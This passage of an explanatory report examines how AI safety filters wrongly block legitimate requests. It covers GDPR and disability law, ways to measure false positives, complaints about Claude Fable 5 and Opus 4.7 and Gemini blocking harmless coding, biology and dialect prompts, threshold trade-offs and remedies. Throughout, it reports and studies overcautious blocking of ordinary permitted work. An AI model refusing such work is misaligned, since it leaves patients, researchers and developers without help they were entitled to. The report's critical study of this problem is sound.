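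These rules fit private chatbot questions poorly. Chatbots store conversations, so a lawyer could argue that they are hosting services, but a block usually prevents an answer instead of restricting something the user has published. A provider may also block content as a precaution, without accusing the user of breaking any rule. A single blocked request would probably not qualify, though an account suspension would be more likely to. The law clearly applies when a social network uses a guard model to remove a post, and the network is responsible for the removal even if another company made the model.

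The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. A block that prevented someone from applying for a benefit by its deadline might be serious enough, especially if there was no other way to apply, but one unanswered homework question wouldn't be. The UK rewrote its version of this rule in 2025 to allow more automated decisions, but kept human review for significant ones.

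Usually the deployer would answer, because it decides how to use its customers' data and the provider only processes it on the deployer's instructions. OpenAI would answer if the person was using ChatGPT directly. Responsibility is less certain when a deployer relies heavily on a provider's score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court decided that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. A court might apply the same reasoning to a filter, though SCHUFA decided for itself how to use people's data and many AI providers don't.

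Even after a single block, a user can ask the company for a copy of their personal data, and the company normally has a month to reply. If it has kept a record of the block linked to the user's account, the copy may include the category or score the filter assigned. That could help the user find out whether a filter was responsible, though it won't get them the answer they asked for.

### Disability and discrimination law

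Under the UK Equality Act, a business must plan ahead for disabled customers' needs and make reasonable adjustments without charging them. A clinic whose chatbot cuts off answers without alerting screen-reader users could have to make the notice accessible or offer a telephone line. One block wouldn't prove a breach if the patient could easily get the answer another way, but the claim would be much stronger if the chatbot were the only way to reach a nurse. The clinic would be responsible for its own service even if it couldn't change the provider's filter, although this lack of control might affect which adjustments a court considered reasonable.

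The same Act prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good enough justification. Race includes ethnic and national origins, so a filter that blocked one group's dialect far more often than others could be indirect discrimination. The company could argue that the filter is a proportionate way to prevent harm, but this would be difficult if it could have closed the gap with little effort, as Kim and colleagues did in one experiment by adding about 40 dialect examples. A single user could bring a claim but would need evidence about the whole group, which usually only the company has.

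The Americans with Disabilities Act also requires businesses open to the public to communicate effectively with disabled customers and make reasonable changes to their practices. US courts disagree about whether it covers a business that exists only online, so a hospital's chatbot is a clearer case than one run by a company with no public premises. A customer who wins a case against a business under the Act can get a court order to fix the problem but not compensation. Public bodies have similar duties under another part of the Act. The Act wouldn't help a dialect speaker who wasn't disabled.

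The European Accessibility Act covers only certain services, including consumer banking, e-books and online shopping. It requires accessible design, so it could apply when a bank's chatbot gives a blank reply or one that a screen reader doesn't announce. It doesn't require the bank to answer any particular question. A filter would probably comply if it blocked blind and sighted customers equally and gave both clear notice of what had happened.

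### Rights to reach a human being

A right to reach a person may help more than a right to contest the filter, because the customer doesn't have to prove that the block was wrong. Since June 2026, EU rules have required companies selling financial services at a distance to offer human help if they use online tools such as chatbots. A customer can ask for it before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Someone whose question about a loan was blocked could ask to speak to a person at the lender straight away. National laws put the rules into practice, so the details may vary between countries.

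Spain's law covers more businesses. It applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy, telecoms and banking. They can't rely only on automated customer service, and must let customers speak to a person if they ask. A customer could use this right after a single block, since it depends on the request and not on the cause of the problem. The electricity company or bank would be responsible, even if the filter belonged to Google or OpenAI. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt, so the law's effects aren't yet visible.

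The United States has no equivalent general right. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced plans in 2024 for a rule that would let bank customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but hadn't completed it when the administration changed in January 2025.

None of these rights requires a model provider to employ people who answer blocked questions. The rights work when the deployer has someone who knows the subject, such as a nurse or a loan adviser. A person who uses a chatbot directly for advice on medicines or code may reach a support employee who can explain the block but can't answer the question.

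## How do deployers measure wrongful blocks, and what do they miss?

Deployers can easily count a filter's blocks, but to find out how many were wrongful, someone has to judge the blocked requests, often without knowing who sent them or why. Many deployers therefore rely on prepared test prompts, which don't resemble real traffic, or on complaints, which most affected people never make.

### Tests with harmless prompts

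The easiest way to measure wrongful blocks is to send a filter harmless requests and count how many it blocks. XSTest, a public test set from 2023, has 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, including a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts that language models wrote to sound harmful without being harmful.

These sets help a deployer compare two filters before launch and see which harmless wording triggers them. They can't establish an everyday false-positive rate, because the prompts are deliberately difficult. XSTest is also too small to detect rare errors. If a filter blocked none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the true rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 1.2%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts, so a deployer would need about 6,000 prompts with no blocks to show that the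 rate was below 0.05%.

A low rate of wrongful blocks on one set of harmless prompts doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around a small open model and adjusted those with a threshold to block 1% of a set of 805 ordinary instructions. The rate didn't stay at 1% on other harmless text. One filter separated two harmless collections better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it may have been responding to the style of the text.

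Anthropic's flag rates also differed between datasets. Cunningham and colleagues set two systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one flagged 0.073% and the other 0.038%. WildChat therefore overstated the flag rate on Anthropic's traffic, but a deployer with more specialised customers could easily find the opposite.

Testing each filter separately can also give the wrong false-refusal rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated a rate of 60% by combining the results for their individual safeguards, but the rate for the complete system was 83%. One layer can alter the prompt that the next layer reads, so deployers should test the whole product. A test that sent only short, isolated questions would have missed the blocked "hello!" in Cursor, where the filter also read the earlier conversation and the code.

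Public test prompts become less useful over time, because developers can train a filter on them and raise its score without improving how it handles other prompts. Sabadin and colleagues recommend keeping test sets out of training data and replacing them regularly.

### Running a filter without letting it block

A deployer can avoid the problem of unrealistic prompts by running the filter on live traffic in the background. The filter scores each request but doesn't stop it, so its mistakes don't block users. The model still answers, and reviewers can read the answers that the filter would have blocked.

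Amazon offers this as "detect mode", which AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends for checking whether a guardrail works as the deployer expects. A newer Amazon interface only detects. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), it returns severity and confidence scores and leaves the response to the deployer's software. A deployer that saves the scores can work out, without repeating the test, how many requests any threshold would have blocked.

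Microsoft has a similar setting called "annotate only". In early 2025, customers using OpenAI's models on Azure needed Microsoft's approval to turn it on, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. For other customers, Microsoft can still report the severity of content that a filter is set to let through. A business that blocks only high-severity content could count its medium-severity requests to estimate the effect of a stricter setting.

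A background run gives a flag rate, which counts correct and wrongful blocks together. Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's newer system this way from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The main text of their paper doesn't report how many flagged requests were harmless. The month also included holidays in many countries, so students and laboratory staff may have sent fewer questions than usual.

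Measuring old and new filters on similar traffic makes comparisons fairer. Anthropic's published 87% improvement comes from comparing a rate per request with an older rate per conversation. Cunningham and colleagues also report a rate of 0.073% on production traffic for a system of the older design. The newer system's rate of 0.05% is just under a third lower.

### Reviewing a sample of blocks

To turn a flag rate into a false-positive rate, a company can have people review a random sample of blocked requests:

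false-positive rate = flag rate × share of blocks that were wrongful / share of all requests that were legitimate

Suppose a filter blocks 0.05% of requests and reviewers find that 85% of those blocks were wrongful. The 85% is hypothetical and unrelated to the 85% fall in biology fallbacks that Anthropic reported in August. Out of a million requests, the filter blocks 500, of which 425 are legitimate. Nearly all the traffic is legitimate, so the false-positive rate is about 425 in a million, or 0.04%.

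The company doesn't need to know exactly how many harmful requests it receives. If 1% of all requests were harmful, the result would rise only from 0.0425% to 0.0429%.

The reviewers' findings don't affect the rate much either. The rate would be 0.03% if they had found only 60% of blocks wrongful, and 0.05% if they had found all of them wrongful. When harmful requests are rare, the flag rate is therefore roughly an upper limit on the false-positive rate. The review is more useful for showing whether most of the people a filter stops have done anything wrong.

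A modest sample is enough for this. If reviewers judge 170 of 200 blocks wrongful, the true share is probably between 79% and 89%. Reviewing all 200 at five minutes each would take about 17 hours. Estimates for single subjects would be less certain. If 50 of the 200 blocks concerned biology, the margin of error for biology would be about ten percentage points. A clinic whose chatbot receives 10,000 questions a month would have about five blocks at this rate, so it could review them all.

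A random sample of blocks overrepresents people who retry. Someone who sends a blocked question six times contributes six blocks, while someone who gives up after the first block contributes one. Reviewers should therefore also count how many different people the filter blocked.

### Who decides that a request was legitimate?

Benchmark designers, the provider's reviewers, the deployer's staff and users may all judge the same request differently. A provider's reviewers usually follow a set of rules. Anthropic rewrote its rules with advice from internal and external experts when it narrowed its biology filter in August, but a reviewer applying them would still count blocking a vaccine researcher as correct, because the rules cover dual-use work. Changing the rules can also lower the measured false-positive rate without any more users getting answers.

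Reviewers without specialist training may also make mistakes. A request to compare two strains of a virus might alarm a general reviewer but look routine to a virologist. The deployer can often judge a request better than the provider can. For example, a hospital knows that an account belongs to a pharmacist, while the provider sees only the text. But the hospital has far fewer blocks to learn from than the provider does.

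Dialect creates a similar problem. In the earlier research on hate-speech labels, annotators were more likely to call a tweet offensive if they didn't know it was probably in African American English. Reviewers who make this mistake can hide a real difference between groups. Suppose standard English speakers and dialect speakers each send 100,000 legitimate requests, and a filter blocks 50 from the first group and 60 from the second. If reviewers recognise 95% of the blocked standard English requests as legitimate but only 75% of those in dialect, they will count about 48 wrongful blocks for standard English speakers and 45 for dialect speakers, so the group with more wrongful blocks will appear to have fewer.

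Native speakers can help label test sentences, but they also disagree. Sabadin and colleagues report that individual native speakers judged test sentences with 70% accuracy in French and 99% in English. Part of that gap arose because researchers kept only the English sentences whose official label most annotators had agreed with. Dropping disputed cases makes a test cleaner, but those may be the cases in which a filter treats a community unfairly. The paper recommends that anyone who publishes a test state who labelled it, how the labellers are connected to the community and how they settled disagreements.

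A second model could review blocks more cheaply than people could. *PGuard* proposes sending flagged content to a slower model for judgement. But if the two models were trained on similar examples, the reviewer might repeat the filter's mistakes. A company could check for this by having people review some of the same blocks.

### Complaints about Claude Opus 4.7

In April 2026, users filed more than 30 reports on the code-sharing site GitHub about Anthropic's filter blocking seemingly harmless content in Claude Code, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which cites the technology site The Register. Complaints had risen sharply since October 2025, though SC Media gives no figures for the earlier months. The complaints concerned ordinary software development, structural biology, prompts in Russian and material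 for a cybersecurity course. Some customers with approved cybersecurity access also reported that the filter ignored their exemption.

The filters probably did change with Opus 4.7. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, an employee of the code editor Cursor wrote that the new model's filters were noticeably stricter and that Cursor was seeing many false positives on legitimate code. This is better evidence than a single complaint because Cursor has many customers. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy*, one user reported working on the same project for weeks with Opus 4.6 without trouble.

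But the number of complaints doesn't show how often people are wrongly blocked. If one blocked person in 20 files a report, 30 reports mean 600 people were blocked. If only one in 1,000 does, the same 30 reports mean 30,000. The reports also don't show how many people used the model without being blocked. Claude Code may have had more users in April than in October, in which case complaints could have risen even if the filter hadn't changed.

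The timing makes the April figure harder to interpret. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 halfway through the month, on 16 April, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) also traces a month of complaints about worse answers from Claude Code to three changes unrelated to the filter, the last of which the company fixed by 20 April. Users who were already annoyed may have been more willing to report a block.

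Most people who have a problem never write about it. Cursor's forum lists the main discussion of the Opus 4.7 blocks with 28 replies and 6,558 views. Some views were repeat visits or came from curious readers, but many were probably from people who had searched for the error message, read the thread and left. The replies aren't an accurate count of wrongful blocks either, because Cursor staff wrote at least one and the user with the camera-footage project thought the filter had been right.

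Other people never find out about a block. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code resends a request if the output filter stops the reply before Claude has finished thinking or begun its answer. The user sees an error only if the filter stops the second reply too. Fable 5's hidden safeguard was an extreme case, because the people it affected had nothing to report until Anthropic disclosed it.

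People also blame filters for problems with other causes. In November 2026, a developer complained that Claude models were sabotaging machine-learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company didn't weaken such answers while the model was in use, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*). If that is correct, counting the complaint as a wrongful block would attribute the effects of training to a filter.

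Cursor could have estimated how often the filter wrongly blocked requests much better than anyone counting complaints. Its software handles every request its customers send, so it could have compared the shares Anthropic blocked on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Publicly, a Cursor employee asked affected users to reply with their type of project and offered to pass the replies on as a "false positive signal". Those replies could help Anthropic identify which kinds of work the filter misjudged, but not how often it did so.

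### What people do after a block

Deployers can also study what users do after a block to help estimate the harm. Kireyev's method for model refusals would be hard to use on a filter, but a deployer with access to the filter's scores has another option.

A deployer can compare requests that scored just below the blocking threshold with those that scored just above it. The two sets should be very similar, so if users in the blocked set leave more often, the block is probably the reason. Suppose 60% of users just below the threshold send another message, but only 50% of those just above it do. The deployer would need about 385 requests on each side to detect that difference reliably. A large shopping site might have that many, but a clinic with five blocks a month would need more than six years to collect them.

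Even a clear difference in behaviour doesn't show that the blocks were wrongful, because attackers also leave or reword their requests. The records are also easy to misread. The Cursor user who switched models after "hello!" might look, in Anthropic's records, like someone who had finished for the day. The user with the camera-footage project got through after adding a brief explanation. A reviewer might conclude that the block was right because the request needed more explanation, or that it wasted a legitimate user's time.

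### Why differences between groups go unseen

A company can't tell whether its filter blocks disabled people or dialect speakers more often unless it knows which users belong to those groups. Few companies record this, and they have good reasons not to. European data-protection law gives extra protection to information about health and ethnic origin, and many people wouldn't want to tell a chatbot company about a disability. Websites generally can't detect screen readers. Software could guess a person's dialect from their writing, but it would make mistakes, and users might reasonably object to a company inferring their background.

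Even with this information, small differences are hard to detect because blocks are so rare. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of one group's legitimate requests and 0.10% of another's. A company wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of legitimate requests it needs from each group is approximately:

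n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80%. The result is about 47,000 requests per group, which would produce only about 24 blocks in the first group and 47 in the second. The requirement changes dramatically with the rates:

| False-positive rates to tell apart | Legitimate requests needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.05% and 0.06% | about 860,000 |
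| 0.05% and 0.10% | about 47,000 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |

A clinic whose chatbot received 25 questions a day from blind patients would need about five years to collect 47,000. The formula also assumes that requests are independent, but each person tends to ask about the same subjects repeatedly. If each person sent 50 requests, and the filter's decisions on one person's requests were even slightly correlated (0.05), the company would need about 160,000 requests per group. A large provider could collect that many quickly, but it usually doesn't know which users belong to which group.

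Researchers can avoid both problems by writing the same harmless request in several dialects, as Kim and colleagues did, or by asking volunteers from each group to share their blocked requests. Difficult prompts make a test more practical because filters get them wrong more often. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, at an error rate of 10%, 200 cases per group are usually enough to detect a group that does ten percentage points worse, and 800 are enough for a five-point difference. However, a difference found on difficult prompts may be much smaller in everyday use.

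Comparing many groups at once can also make a fair filter look biased. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten groups that all had a true error rate of 10%, with 100 test cases each. By chance alone, the worst group's measured error rate was on average 9.2 percentage points higher than the best group's. The same happens at lower rates. If ten groups each sent 47,000 legitimate requests and a filter blocked 0.05% of them on average in every group, the lowest count in any group would typically be about 16 blocks and the highest about 31. A company that published only those two numbers would appear to block one group twice as often as another. Sabadin and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the gap that chance alone would produce beside the observed one.

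### What deployers can see and record

Deployers usually see blocks only after the provider's filter has made them. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists a count of the checks in which a guardrail intervened. That count probably includes answers that the user still received with only a name or email address masked.

Microsoft offers more detail. Its dashboard shows the total number of blocked requests and the block rate, and Microsoft can also break blocks down by category and severity. It warns that developers can't easily know how a filter is working on real traffic without monitoring. A hospital that saw a rise in violence blocks might discover that a new form of discharge note was triggering the filter. But the dashboard counts correct and wrongful blocks together, so the same rise could come from one person sending hundreds of abusive messages.

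The signal Anthropic sends when Claude blocks a request contains no score, so the deployer can't tell a borderline block from a high-confidence one. Anthropic also warns that the wording of the explanation may change, so deployers should count blocks by category.

Counting Claude's blocks can badly understate how many answers came from a weaker model. Suppose a filter blocks the second message in a conversation of ten, and Anthropic sends the remaining eight directly to the fallback model. The weaker model writes nine of the answers, but the replies contain only one marker for a switch. To find the other eight, the deployer has to check the usage data, where Anthropic lists which models ran for each message. The filter never checked those eight messages against the stronger model's limits, so nobody knows how many it would have blocked.

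The deployer also needs a record of what people asked so it can review blocks later. Microsoft says it doesn't store questions or answers for content filtering, which protects users' privacy but means the deployer has to keep its own copies. A clinic might keep only the blocked questions, have a nurse review them, and delete them after a month. It should also record what the patient saw, since a blank reply and a message with a telephone number have very different consequences.

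### What providers publish

Deployers who can't measure wrongful blocks depend on what the provider discloses, and providers often describe these blocks without giving a number. Anthropic's documentation mentions "low volumes of false positives" in the categories where it charges for early blocks, but doesn't give the volumes. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic announced that Fable 5's hidden safeguard would become visible and said that invisible safeguards had let it launch quickly with "very few false positives", again without giving a figure.

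A published percentage may not help either. For example, a deployer couldn't use Anthropic's 85% cut in biology fallbacks to predict how many of its own customers the filter would still block.

Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of its biology filter, in which a fast first stage determines whether content is related to biology and a more compute-intensive check follows where necessary. A biologist can learn from this that the system will probably examine most of their requests, but not how many it will block. Microsoft and Amazon give each customer a count of its own blocked requests, which doesn't help a business that is still choosing a provider.

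Even published averages can hide differences between filters. Cunningham and colleagues compared filters that were each set to flag 0.1% of WildChat and found that one, which used the model's internal signals, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the others. A deployer looking only at the 0.1% would have thought the filters equally suitable for a university.

Social networks face stricter disclosure rules than most chatbots. The EU's Digital Services Act requires services that moderate users' content to publish regular reports that include the possible error rate of their automated tools. Small companies are exempt. A chatbot that blocks private questions probably falls outside this duty for the same reasons that its users can't easily rely on the Act's complaint rules.

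Outside testing has also concentrated on whether filters stop attackers. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, it reported that researchers from a US government centre had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flagged harmless coding requests more often, but gave no rate. An outside group could also measure wrongful blocks by sending the same private set of legitimate requests through each new version of a filter and publishing the share blocked.

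## Who decides how many legitimate requests are blocked?

The provider mostly decides how many legitimate requests are blocked, because it writes the filter's rules and sets the threshold for blocking. Deployers can adjust some filters, but users can rarely change anything. The provider bears only part of the harm from wrongful blocks and from dangerous requests that get through, so its choice may not be best for everyone else.

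### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. Let B be the cost of a wrongful block and M the cost of a missed harm. Blocking the request does damage only if it was legitimate, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × B. Letting it through does damage only if it was harmful, so the expected cost of that is p × M. Blocking costs less when (1 − p) × B is smaller than p × M, which rearranges to:

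p > B / (B + M)

If B is $1 and M is $10,000, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. Even a filter with this ideal threshold would block many legitimate requests, because about 9,999 in every 10,000 requests just above the threshold would be legitimate.

Now suppose the provider bears only $0.10 of B, because users and deployers bear the rest in lost time and work. The best threshold for the provider is then about 0.001%, ten times lower. Allowing a request with a 1 in 20,000 chance of being harmful has an expected cost of $0.50. That is less than the $1 cost of a wrongful block, so the filter should allow it. But the provider blocks it, because a wrongful block costs the provider only $0.10.

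Real filters can't follow this formula exactly. It needs an accurate probability, but many filters produce scores that aren't probabilities. It also needs an estimate of the harm, but the Gemini interface described earlier doesn't use severity. The default method on Google's cloud platform uses both probability and severity, but blocks content if either score reaches the threshold. The formula would combine them, because a 1% chance of a $100 harm has the same expected cost as a 0.01% chance of a $10,000 harm.

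M should also count only the harm that a block prevents. If an attacker can get the same help from an open model, blocking the request prevents little harm.

### Which costs the provider feels

Providers bear some of the harm from wrongful blocks when customers leave for competitors. Workalizer's *Gemini's Overzealous Safety Filter* quotes a developer who complained that Gemini kept flagging its own code, and notes that such problems push people towards ChatGPT. Customers can put pressure on a provider only if they know about the blocks and can switch, and a patient using a clinic's chatbot can't choose its model.

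Providers may also feel too little of M, since the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic are mostly strangers to the company. If a provider felt 10% of B but only 1% of M, its threshold would be about 0.1%, ten times the best threshold for everyone, and it would block too little. So users bearing most of the cost of wrongful blocks doesn't prove that providers block too much. When M is much larger than B, whether a provider blocks too much or too little depends on which cost it feels a larger share of.

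Lawsuits can make a provider bear more of M. According to Tech Brew's *Google Gemini beefs up mental health support* (2026), Google gave Gemini a crisis-hotline button that stays visible throughout a conversation, a month after the family of a man who died by suicide sued the company. The lawsuit may not have caused the change, since *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) presents it as part of Google's long-standing work on mental health.

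There is also evidence that people misuse these models for biology. *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026) describes misuse cases that Anthropic published. Such cases show that p isn't zero, but they don't provide a rate to use in the formula.

Adding up costs also ignores who bears them. A thousand blocks that cost $1 each count the same whether they affect a thousand people once or one virologist a thousand times. If a company measures B by lost revenue, blocking someone on a free plan counts as almost no cost, even if that person needs half an hour to retype the question. The strangers an attack would hurt never agreed to the risk and may get no benefit from the model, which is a reason to give M extra weight.

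### Why Fable 5 blocked almost all biology

Anthropic's earlier filters blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said it was blocking more requests because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and because its models had become much better at real scientific tasks. In one test, the models predicted how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained its own models for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

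In August, Anthropic added that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities they "could not find anywhere else". If that is right, a block prevents much more harm than if open models offered the same help. The company also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic didn't publish an estimate of p or M.

A hypothetical example shows how this reasoning can lead to a very broad filter. If M is $1 billion and B is $1, the threshold is about one in a billion. Suppose one in ten million biology requests comes from an attacker. A filter that can't distinguish between biology requests should block them all, because each has an expected cost of $100. A better filter might separate out school questions, of which only one in 100 billion is harmful. It should allow these, because each has an expected cost of one cent.

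A provider could therefore block a question about giraffes in June and answer it in August without changing its view of the harms involved. A weakness of the argument is that nobody can measure a probability of one in a billion, so a large enough M can justify almost any block.

Anthropic's other reason was that it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Biologists lost fairly little compared with a delay, because they would have been using an older model in the meantime anyway. More than 95% of sessions had no fallback, so waiting would have held up a large majority to spare a minority. This seems a good reason to launch with a broad filter, but it doesn't explain why the filter wasn't better by June. The rewrite took several weeks, and Anthropic could perhaps have started it earlier.

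Researchers and developers objected immediately. The Register article *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz complaining that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Developers reported being blocked while working on a security architect's CV and asked Anthropic to allow software for managing non-research laboratories. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals.

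A better filter would resolve most of those complaints. But Reece (2026) also quotes the developer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who objected to the blocked medical questions and to Anthropic restricting harmless AI research after benefiting from other people's open research. The second objection is to the company's right to decide, so it would remain even if the filter made no mistakes.

#### The August rewrite

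Anthropic's biology filter learns from a "constitution", a set of written rules for what to block and allow. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the filter and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

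The new filter blocked far fewer everyday questions. But *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking had become a running joke, and quotes one observer's quip that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made.

Anthropic didn't publish how many harmful requests the old and new filters missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came entirely from more accurate filtering or partly from the company accepting more risk. The experts could advise, but Anthropic made the final decision.

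### The reported changes to Gemini's filters

Google has given Gemini users much less explanation. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, collects complaints that Google tightened the filters in its consumer app around 26 August. In the release notes, Google mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". One user reported that Gemini treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. Writers reported that mentioning blood could bring up a crisis helpline instead of a reply.

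This is weak evidence. The post relies on reviews and forum comments, and gives two dates a month apart for one of its main sources. It also cites a fall in the app's Play Store rating from 4.66 to 3.86 stars, but reviewers may have disliked other parts of the update. Google doesn't seem to have confirmed that it tightened the filters, and it hasn't published a block rate for the app. If the reports about helplines are accurate, the crisis support that Google added in April may have caused the problem. A measure meant to reduce serious harm would then have made wrongful blocks more common.

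The record is longer for AI Studio, Google's website for trying out Gemini models. In the forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, users trace a similar change to about 11 March 2026, when blocks began removing unfinished answers from the screen instead of leaving them there. One reported example was a scene with a baby eating ice cream. Participants said they had supplied examples at Google's request and then waited more than 11 days without an explanation. By 20 November, the thread had 322 replies and 22,303 views, according to a list of related discussions beneath a post by Balinor.

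An Iranian user in the same thread reported that AI Studio repeatedly blocked a request in Persian but accepted it in English. It gave the reason as "other". In its cloud documentation, Google uses that code for any reason not listed elsewhere, and notes beside it that the service doesn't support every language. Limited language support might explain the difference, but a user who saw only the code couldn't tell whether the problem was the language or the request.

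The March change may not have involved the filters that developers can adjust. According to Google's cloud documentation, the company doesn't update those filters for a model it has already released. If AI Studio follows the same policy, a sudden change on an existing model must have come from somewhere else, such as Google's fixed protections.

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* says the company aims to be "maximally helpful" while avoiding real-world harm or offence, without explaining how it weighs one against the other. Anthropic didn't quantify the trade-off either, but it announced the broad biology filter, gave its reasons and later described the changes. Gemini users had to work out from their own blocked requests whether anything had changed.

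### What deployers can change

Providers usually let deployers adjust filters for insults, violence and sexual content, but keep control of the most dangerous subjects.

| Service | What deployers can change | What stays with the provider |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | The severity at which each filter blocks | Permission to turn a filter partly or fully off |
| Gemini | Thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexual and dangerous content | Protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons |
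| Claude Fable | The fallback model and the message users see | The blocked subjects and the threshold |

The Gemini row draws on Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*. For Claude, vetted customers can get looser filters through the verification programmes.

On Azure, a hospital could raise the violence threshold from medium to high so that ordinary descriptions of wounds got through. If the filter still blocked notes about severe injuries, the hospital would need Microsoft's approval to turn it off. In early 2025, Microsoft accepted applications for full control of the filters only from "managed customers", and according to its documentation, nobody could become one at the time. A small clinic without that status therefore could not remove the remaining blocks.

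A provider's update can also make a deployer's settings useless. In *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a developer describes an app that helped rape survivors turn their own accounts into reports for police, lawyers or therapists. The app worked until Google changed Gemini. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* reports that Jack Darcy, a developer in Brisbane, had the same problem and found that the filter settings stopped working after Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. These accounts come from the developer's side, but they describe one of the most serious harms a wrongful block could cause.

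According to a participant in *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, Google's terms make developers responsible for choosing suitable safety settings, even though Google's filters can override them. The two rules are compatible, since a provider can set a minimum level of filtering and leave the rest to developers. But developers can't take much responsibility for a service that may change without notice.

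The formula offers a way to decide who should control each filter. A support service for survivors knows how a block harms its users and would have to deal with most of the harm from a distressing answer, so it is well placed to set the threshold for descriptions of violence. It would bear very little of the harm from a biological weapon, so the provider has a good reason to keep control of the filter on that subject. Control is already divided roughly this way, but the division fails when a provider's fixed protections also block ordinary accounts of violence or illness.

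### Remedies

#### Two-stage checks

Two-stage checks most directly reduce the provider's computing costs. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, an early two-stage system needed about 28% as much computing as the previous generation of filters, and the final version needed 3.5%. But refusals rose from 0.036% of traffic in the early version to 0.050% in the final one. The systems protected different models, so the increase may not mean much. Still, Anthropic seems to have used the improvement mainly to save money and strengthen protection, since testers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in the final version.

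Users benefit only if the provider uses some of the improvement to block fewer legitimate requests. A cascade can also let through harmful requests that its first stage misses, because the second stage never checks them.

#### Narrower written rules

Narrower rules most help people whose harmless work is close to a dangerous subject. The August rewrite helped patients and students in this way, but not virologists. Detailed exceptions may also help attackers, who can disguise a dangerous request as permitted research.

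Improving the rules can reduce users' privacy. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for Fable 5 traffic, including business customers' data, partly to find and reduce false positives.

#### More dialect and language data

With better training data, filters block fewer legitimate requests from dialect speakers and people who write in other languages. The provider pays to collect that data, but the cost can be small, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment with about 40 dialect examples.

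Adding a language to a filter's training data doesn't guarantee that the filter will work well in it. PolyGuard's training data included Arabic and Hindi, but in tests by Sabadin and colleagues the filter did little better than guessing in either language. They note that guard models rely heavily on machine-translated English examples, and recommend testing filters on sentences that native speakers have written or checked. Hiring enough native speakers would cost more, especially relative to revenue in languages with few paying customers.

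#### Separate thresholds for groups

A separate threshold can help a group whose scores are consistently too high. In the earlier example, a dialect spelling multiplied the estimated odds of harm by four. If it did this to every request in the dialect, harmful or not, raising the threshold for that dialect from 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) to 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) would cancel the effect exactly. The filter would wrongly block fewer requests in the dialect without missing more harm than it does in standard English.

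This doesn't work if the filter can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the dialect. Raising the threshold would then leave the dialect's speakers less protected, as Sabadin and colleagues warn. The filter would also have to guess each user's dialect, and attackers could write in whichever dialect had the loosest threshold.

Separate thresholds are more practical for languages because software can identify them more easily. When an Azure customer asked whether Microsoft's filter was stricter in French, a reply in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* acknowledged that accuracy might vary and suggested changing the severity settings. A business with only French-speaking customers could adjust them, but it would have to find the right setting by trial and error.

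#### Fallback

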